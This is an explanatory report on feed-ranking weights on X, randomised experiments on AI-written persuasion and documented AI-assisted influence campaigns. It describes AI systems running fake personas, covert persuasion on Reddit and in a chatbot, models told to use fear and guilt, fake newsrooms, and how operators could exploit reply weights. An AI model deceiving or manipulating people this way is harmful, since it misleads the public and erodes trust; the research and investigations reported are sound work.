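Emotional contagion is the spread of emotion from one person to another. The largest online test of it ran on Facebook from 11 to 18 January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. For some users, the software hid posts containing a positive word, with a 10% to 90% chance of hiding each post at each viewing. For others, it hid posts containing a negative word in the same way. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random.

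When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When people saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and their share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning the groups' averages differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Only a very large sample could detect a difference that small, and no one would notice it in a friend. The study measured word choice, which people might adjust to suit the tone of their feed without feeling any different.

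In the same experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. A company that wants active users therefore has a reason to keep emotional posts in the feed, even if they barely change anyone's mood.

Publication of the Facebook experiment set off a dispute about consent. The researchers argued that users had agreed to such research by accepting Facebook's data policy at sign-up. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had been working, decided that its ethics programme for human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the journal's decision to publish and noted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects. But he was concerned that Facebook's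 practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### How ranking turns reactions into reach

For each user and each candidate post, X's ranking model predicts how likely that user is to react in various ways. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

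Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023. That version predicted 15 kinds of reaction, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

Suppose the model is scoring, for one commuter, two posts about the invented railway. The calm post explains how compensation works, and the angry one calls the transport minister a thief. The weights below are historical ones from 2023, and the probabilities are made up.

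| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Score | | | 0.079 | | 0.295 |

The commuter is less likely to like the angry post, but its score is nearly four times as high. Over nine-tenths of that score comes from the chance of a reply, and the formula gives "this is a lie" the same weight as "exactly". An operator can therefore raise a post's score by provoking angry objections, without convincing anyone.

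The example omits other reactions, including negative feedback such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says this feedback had a high weight, so a post that the model predicted would annoy people could still rank low. It adds that platforms often change their weights. Twitter's seem to have changed even within 2023. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* says a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, twice the ratio in the table, possibly because Twitter revised its published list.

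### What X has published since 2023

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the code for a new algorithm and to repeat the release every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the first release came on 20 January and that the new system adapts the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. xAI's *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, still defines a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

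Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the working weights arrived on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about 60 predictions, up from 15. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply has fallen to 5. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and reporting a post has a weight of −234.

With these weights, and a repost still weighted at 1, the calm railway post scores 0.045 and the angry one 0.125. The gap has narrowed, and the two posts would tie if the model predicted just a 1 in 2,900 chance that the commuter would report the angry one and no chance that he would report the calm one. The model predicts separately for each viewer, so the same post could do well among people who already hate the minister, who are unlikely to report it, and disappear from the feeds of people who admire him. That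 would produce much the same pattern as the 2017 study found, with moral anger circulating mainly inside one camp.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of the likes and reports a post has already received. It is therefore a myth that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). For the same reason, a thousand fake likes don't add 500 points to a post. They might still help it indirectly, because the system retrieves engagement counts for the posts it considers.

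The 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people looked at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute approved, arguing that rewarding such passive signals promotes trashy content that people stare at but would never share. The 2026 code adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second of predicted viewing. Ten seconds would add 0.04, almost as much as everything else about the calm post combined, though the true balance depends on how the model scales its predictions.

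This code contains no reference to anger. If angry posts do well, it is because the model has learned from past behaviour that people react to them, and a list of weights doesn't show that. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly criticised the January release for leaving Grok's role in choosing posts unclear. Researchers have to examine real feeds to find out which kinds of posts the algorithm promotes.

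### Experiments on the feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for each participant with the newest posts from accounts the participant followed. The algorithm's picks were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Participants didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Ranking posts by what participants said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reduced exposure to the other side's views.

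A newer study suggests that this mismatch persisted after the algorithm changed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, co-written by Ziv Epstein of Stanford University. The research found that X's feed put engagement above everything else. The feed also showed more ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger, to people who called themselves Democrats. The reasons remain unclear, but one possibility that would fit the formula is that people who argue with posts they hate generate the replies that the model predicts and rewards.

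*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested whether hostility in a feed affects the people who see it. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, the researchers used a browser extension with a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in participants' X feeds. People who saw less of this material felt somewhat warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt somewhat colder. The method is useful to outside researchers because it doesn't require X's cooperation.

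The third experiment changed the whole feed. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 2023 Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. People switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. People switched the other way hardly changed their views or whom they followed.

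This result is compatible with the reranking experiment, where reducing hostility made a difference, because the two interventions removed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed regardless of who wrote them. Switching to a chronological feed removes the algorithm's picks but keeps the accounts the user follows, including any the algorithm introduced. Nature Asia gives this as part of the explanation, because the algorithm had changed users' political surroundings and those changes remained after it was switched off. Piccardi and colleagues also measured feelings about the other party, whereas the chronological feed experiment measured policy priorities, and the two need not respond to the same change.

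A persona in an influence campaign can also keep the followers it gains from one furious viral post. It can then reach them with calm posts in a chronological feed.

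## Whether emotional appeals or facts change minds

Repost counts measure how far a post spreads rather than whether it persuades, so researchers study persuasion with randomised experiments. In recent years, these have included very large experiments in which language models generate the persuasive messages. In the most thorough of these, text full of factual claims changed opinions more than stories or moral appeals did. This result is fairly well supported for long conversations but much less certain for short posts, and it does not hold when the goal is to make people act.

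### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI-written message can turn people against the invented railway. They ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that the government should cancel it. Software randomly picks who reads the message and who reads something unrelated, and everyone answers the question again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their final answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

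Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 49 among people who read the message, and from 40 to 42 in the control group, perhaps because the first question made people think about the issue. The effect is then 7 percentage points (49 − 42), whereas a study without a control group would have reported 9. This is an average change along the scale and doesn't mean that 7 people in 100 switched sides. Everyone may have shifted slightly, or a few people a lot. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

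A follow-up survey weeks later shows how much of the effect has lasted. Without one, a study measures only what people say a few minutes after reading.

### Eight strategies, 19 models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three such experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. Most participants chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions on subjects such as housing, healthcare and immigration. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In each one, the model followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random:

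- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible.
- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the listener's views before arguing.
- **Norms:** show that similar or important people agree.
- **Debate:** use rhetorical techniques from the UK Parliament.
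- **Mega:** use any mixture of the above.

The information instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is good evidence that such claims help persuade people, but the 0.3 figure is less certain because an instruction that adds facts may also change a model's tone or confidence.

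None of the eight instructions was a plain appeal to fear or anger. Storytelling comes closest, but it may be less persuasive coming from an AI, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see an AI as less empathic than a human. Their consent form told participants that they might be talking to an AI. An AI persona that passes for a worried farmer might not have this disadvantage, so the experiment can't rule out that its stories would persuade people more than its statistics.

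### What made the models more persuasive and less accurate

Post-training, the further training after a model learns from its main body of text, increased persuasiveness more than model size did. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift an opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the second model chose one. With open-weight models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers' trend line predicts a gain of only 1.6 points from using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training.

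An influence operation could therefore work without the largest models, but it would have trouble copying the training method. The second model was trained on data from people who stated their opinions before and after a conversation, and operators get almost no feedback of that kind on X.

Giving the chatbot personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points. The researchers tried several methods and none added more than a point, including those that used the listener's age, ideology and party along with the listener's own explanation of their view.

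Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, the fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the GPT-4o version that made over 25 claims, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under the information instruction, so nine or ten claims in a typical conversation were probably wrong. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

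The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." It is more likely that the false claims appear because a model pressed for many claims runs out of good ones. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, though, so "facts" in these results means statements that sound like evidence. An operator can bypass readers' judgement as effectively by flooding them with such statements as by frightening them.

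### Election conversations and personalised debates

Strong partisans might resist evidence about a candidate more than evidence about housing. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this by having participants talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations moved candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

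*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that persuasion fell by more than half when researchers stopped the models from using facts and evidence. This is stronger evidence for the role of facts than a count of claims, because the researchers tested the effect of removing them. Outperforming a campaign advert shows little, however, because earlier research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put the effect of such adverts on vote choice at 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

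A well-known result suggests that personal data matters more than Hackenburg and colleagues found. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, which Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* lists as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's advantage without the details was smaller and not statistically significant.

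The personal details may not have made the difference, because one significant result and one non-significant result can easily differ by chance. The estimate is also very imprecise, since the details could be associated with anything from a 26% to a 161% increase in the odds of persuading someone. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study, probably the best guide, estimated the benefit of personalisation at under half a point.

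### Experiments that tested emotion directly

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, came closer to testing the tactics people fear. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on outsiders and false urgency. In another, they did not tell it to use these techniques and instructed it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side. The experiments included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

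On public policy, both versions of the AI were more persuasive than the cards, but the manipulative version was no more persuasive than the other. It did have an advantage in parts of the other two subjects, where it strengthened people's existing preferences about investments more and reversed more of their preferences about health supplements. Perhaps fear works better when people's own savings or health are at risk. The policy result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because only 30% of the manipulative version's replies used any of the manipulative techniques, compared with 9% of the other version's. A model that followed its instructions more closely might have produced a larger difference.

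*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) tested short arguments, which are more like posts. Language models added emotional wording to arguments with faulty logic while keeping the logic the same. Readers' scores for identifying the fallacies fell by 14.5% on a standard measure of accuracy, but they rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing. Chen and Eger had found a similarly modest effect in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025). The intensity of the emotion made no difference in over half of cases, and where it did, it more often helped than hurt, especially in political debates. Emotional wording may therefore do more to hide an argument's faults than to make it convincing.

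Showing emotion can also make people distrust or dislike the speaker. Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov found in six experiments that people doubted the sincerity of strangers' emotions about climate change. According to Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*, nearly 6,400 participants saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts. The headline overstates the results, because participants liked the emotional speakers less but did not care less about climate change. Being disliked may still harm an AI persona, which needs people to trust it over months.

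The clearest exception to the finding for facts is in getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address after talking to an AI. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combined strategy did best, at 23.7. An instruction to arouse empathy and moral outrage raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so emotional appeals had no special advantage either. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign worked better.

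Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. This matches the distinction Goldstein and colleagues drew between operations that persuade people and operations that rouse those who already agree. A campaign that wants to draw a crowd to a protest has little need to convert opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would underestimate its effect. But arousing emotion doesn't guarantee action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), personalised letters about climate change made American parents feel more empathy but produced no consistent change in behaviour.

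### The secret experiment on Reddit

All the participants in those studies had agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid that limitation by experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They ran the experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

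From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from the person's Reddit history. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose one, which a researcher then checked for harmful content.

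| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but that comparison is weaker than it appears in the table. They randomised which kind of AI replied to a post, but not whether a person or an AI did. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure included everyone who replied. The researchers also dropped posts that users later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061. Posters can award a delta for one good point without changing their overall opinion. They had also asked people to challenge their views, which few people on X do.

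The comparison among the AI conditions is more trustworthy because assignment to them was random. The guessed personal details made almost no difference, as in the *Science* study. A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provided a better test of humans against AI. Its human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

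The Zurich accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Besides harming the people they deceived, these personas make the result harder to interpret. An argument about sexual violence has more authority and emotional force when it seems to come from a survivor, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the argument from that of the false biography.

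The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the community's rules did not allow it. The researchers said the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. The summary therefore remains preliminary, but it does support the worrying observation that no user publicly suspected the accounts of being AI during four months of debate.

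### From a paid conversation to a glance at a post

Most people who see a post on X never talk to its author, so the effect of reading a message is more relevant than the effect of a conversation. In two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message instead of chatting. Messages by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and those by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that written messages shifted opinions, even on divisive policies such as an assault weapons ban. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2025) that the effects were relatively small.

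Even these messages had advantages over a tweet. At 200 words, they were roughly four times as long as a standard 280-character post, and the researchers had recruited people to read them. A short post has room for one or two claims. If each moved readers by 0.3 points, as in the conversations, the post would move only those who read it properly, and by well under a point.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot persuades people during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The other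 participants used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved opinions by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation moved them by 21 points.

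Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention of it. Even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who had never received the argument, which doubled the effect to 0.068, it was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

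The experiment is a useful but imperfect stand-in for a feed because the hidden arguments were close to the length of a tweet, with a median of 54 words, and appeared while the user was thinking about something else. A campaign on X has the advantage of being able to show posts to people who never raised the subject and make one opinion appear to come from many people. However, the chatbot was a familiar assistant answering the user's own question, while a persona is usually a stranger competing with everything else on the screen. Neither difference is a reason to expect scattered posts to produce the large effects seen in the laboratory.

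A message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness for how much opinion it changes in total. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. For example, moving 200,000 readers by a tenth of a point produces the same total change as moving 5,000 readers by four points. The 27% advantage of the information instruction is small compared with such differences in reach, so an angry post that spreads widely could shift more opinion in total than a better-argued one that few people see.

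The advantage of factual claims should carry over best to the parts of X that resemble the experiments, such as long reply threads and private messages, where an agent can keep answering someone who wants to argue. Personal data probably adds little on X too, since it added little both in paid surveys and among unsuspecting Reddit users. Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). An honestly labeled agent might therefore still persuade people in a long reply thread, if they kept reading.

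## Campaigns in which people directed AI-written posts

In most of the AI campaigns that investigators have documented on X, people chose the subject, wrote the instructions and decided where the text would go. They used the model to write the text and, increasingly, to write code.

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University identified the fox8 botnet, 1,140 Twitter accounts whose unknown operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency and dubious news sites. The posts appealed to readers' hopes of easy money. The operators revealed their use of ChatGPT by publishing some of its refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model". In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that investigators had traced 968 X accounts to Meliorator, software that staff at the Russian state broadcaster RT had helped to develop. It generated fictitious Americans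 who defended Russia's war in Ukraine and benefited from readers' trust in a compatriot. In 2025 Anthropic discovered that a company was using its model, Claude, to run about 100 political personas on X and Facebook for clients. Claude wrote the comments and decided which posts each persona should like, share or ignore. The personas mostly took moderate positions and tried to build lasting relationships instead of provoking outrage.

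### How an electricity bill became propaganda

"Data Center Bandwagon", a Chinese campaign in which invented Americans complained about electricity bills, can be examined closely because some of its operators' instructions to ChatGPT are public. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments in China. OpenAI found them through their use of ChatGPT and banned them.

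The campaign started from a genuine news story. PJM, which runs the power grid across much of the eastern United States, holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auction for 2027/2028 hit its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. If a household draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest and pays the full price of that capacity, its share is about $1 a day (333.44 × 0.003), which is enough to worry about.

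The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments based on a regional newspaper's reporting. They told it to present rising capacity prices as a result of peak demand, attribute that demand to data centres and AI, and argue that ordinary households ended up paying. The accounts that posted the results on X added hashtags such as #capacityauction. A comic strip that X later published as an example was titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!", according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

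The whole appeal has five steps, some much sounder than others.

| Step | How well it stands up | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity prices are high | True, and the accounts linked to real reports | Worry |
| AI data centres are the reason | Partly true, but there are other causes | Blame |
| Households will pay | Largely true, since suppliers tend to pass the cost on | Anxiety about one's own bill |
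| Data-centre operators are getting rich at the public's expense | A judgement about fairness, which a cartoon can make without arguing for it | Resentment |
| "We" are the ones paying | False, since the people behind the accounts were probably contractors in China | Solidarity |

Blaming data centres has some factual support. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that electricity prices had risen by up to 267% in areas near them. That figure is a maximum, and capacity prices also depend on how many old power stations close and how quickly new ones connect to the grid. A comic strip that blames data centres leaves this out.

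Even so, most of the appeal would still work on a reader who checked the facts. Someone who looked up the auction would probably still worry about the bill, and might well still be angry. The manipulation is in the word "we", which makes invented Americans look like real people who agree with each other.

The operators combined factual claims, which help to persuade people in conversations, with blame for an outside group, which tends to go with wider sharing. This mixture fits the research on persuasion rather well, though the operators may not have known that research. They blamed rich companies rather than a political party. Resentment of rich companies is common among Republicans and Democrats, so the same cartoon could work on both.

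The same operators also addressed Chinese people living abroad, using a tactic that OpenAI thinks is new. They invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and had ChatGPT write messages from them to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the US. The messages urged the YouTuber to talk about the failures of American policy. If that had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person with an existing audience, and investigators could not have removed it as fake.

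OpenAI's June report also describes "Tech and Tariffs", a campaign by a different group of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons accusing the US of trying to dominate technology and of betraying its allies, and asked that the cartoons show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. The comments were in English, Italian and Japanese, and appealed to resentment of American power. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform on command.

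Related accounts on X tried to scare people instead, with invented stories about how a leak of ChatGPT data had harmed the accounts' owners. OpenAI's models don't seem to have written these stories. OpenAI connected the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they kept reposting that campaign's material, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours. OpenAI gives no total number of accounts for either campaign.

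### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had been posting about American AI and energy policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years.

TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, how many people the posts had reached, or what the other accounts, which made up 99.9% of the network, were doing. The article's full headline nevertheless says the bots posted "to thousands of followers". X also didn't say when the posts had appeared.

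Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched the university's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published. Stan reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. The accounts had posted two or three times each before X suspended them. Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

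That is probably close to the truth, though a bit stronger than his evidence. He searched for one hashtag and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and a post without likes or replies may still have had a few readers. But an account that lasts for three posts is very unlikely to find an audience, while X's announcement about the bots had 3.2 million views.

The announcement may not have been about a new campaign either. OpenAI had already listed the hashtag #capacityauction in June, and TechSpot noticed that at least two of the cartoons X gave as examples had appeared in OpenAI's report. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* also says the bots probably made their images with ChatGPT. So X was probably describing, at least in part, the campaign that OpenAI had exposed two months before, using posts that were by then seven months old.

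### How opponents used the finding against real critics

Politicians and developers were blaming Beijing for opposition to data centres well before X's statement. In May, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* recounts that by June, Senator Tom Cotton was asking the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate, and Republican leaders of a House committee had written to the FBI and the White House about foreign campaigns.

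X's announcement added a large, memorable number to this argument. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) made the claim of influence in its headline, although the article calls organic opposition "very real". The Daily Wire went further and credited bots with prompting states such as Maine to ban new data centres. Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, had already been saying that China was partly behind the opposition, and Alabama Daily News (2026) reported X's finding alongside his claim.

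X's findings don't support any of this. There is good evidence that Chinese operators tried to exploit the issue, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, let alone that a protester in Utah works for them. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, was careful about this in June, telling reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

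In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Posts from January that nobody liked or answered can't plausibly explain a rise of that size. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that if Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, agree on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop".

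Richards finds a subtler version of the problem in research by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. The New York Times reported on the research in July. Alethea collected examples of Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media attacking American data centres. On Richards' reading, nearly all the examples were translations or reposts of American journalists' work, often for readers outside the US. For example, pro-Russian accounts shared thermal images that the American broadcaster PBS had already aired. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that suggesting otherwise "would be dishonest". But it also warned that this activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition".

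Richards' title slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI did document a covert operation with false identities. But Richards is right that a label like "foreign influence" can cover both a network of accounts posing as Americans and a Chinese newspaper summarising Reuters, and readers will tend to assume it means the fake accounts. Critics of data centres then have to prove that they are real, so the fake accounts harmed them without persuading anybody.

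### Newsrooms and voter maps for sale

In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. Two of them, both run by companies that sell influence, operated large networks on X.

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, operated about 70 websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Each had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on and shared the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who didn't exist.

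Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and others by rewriting real journalism. LKM's prompts set each article's format and length so that software could publish it automatically. Claude often turned one story into versions with opposite politics for different audiences. For example, a report about a mining licence could become good news about jobs on one site and a betrayal of the country on another. Claude also added a political angle to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The network could appeal to pride or anger, depending on who was paying, and it presented both as local news, which people are less likely to read as campaigning.

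Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify any client and found no sign that a government was in charge. The sites carried 318 articles about Congo, mostly favourable to its government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, though it is under 4% of all the articles. The better evidence for Anthropic's suspicion is that the Congo page was the most shared in the network, and that most of the fake personas following its X accounts in the first weeks had ties to the country.

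The sites were clearly coordinated. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another, which independent newsrooms don't do. All of them ran from a single web deployment, so Anthropic's investigators could trace them to one operator. Anthropic rates the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

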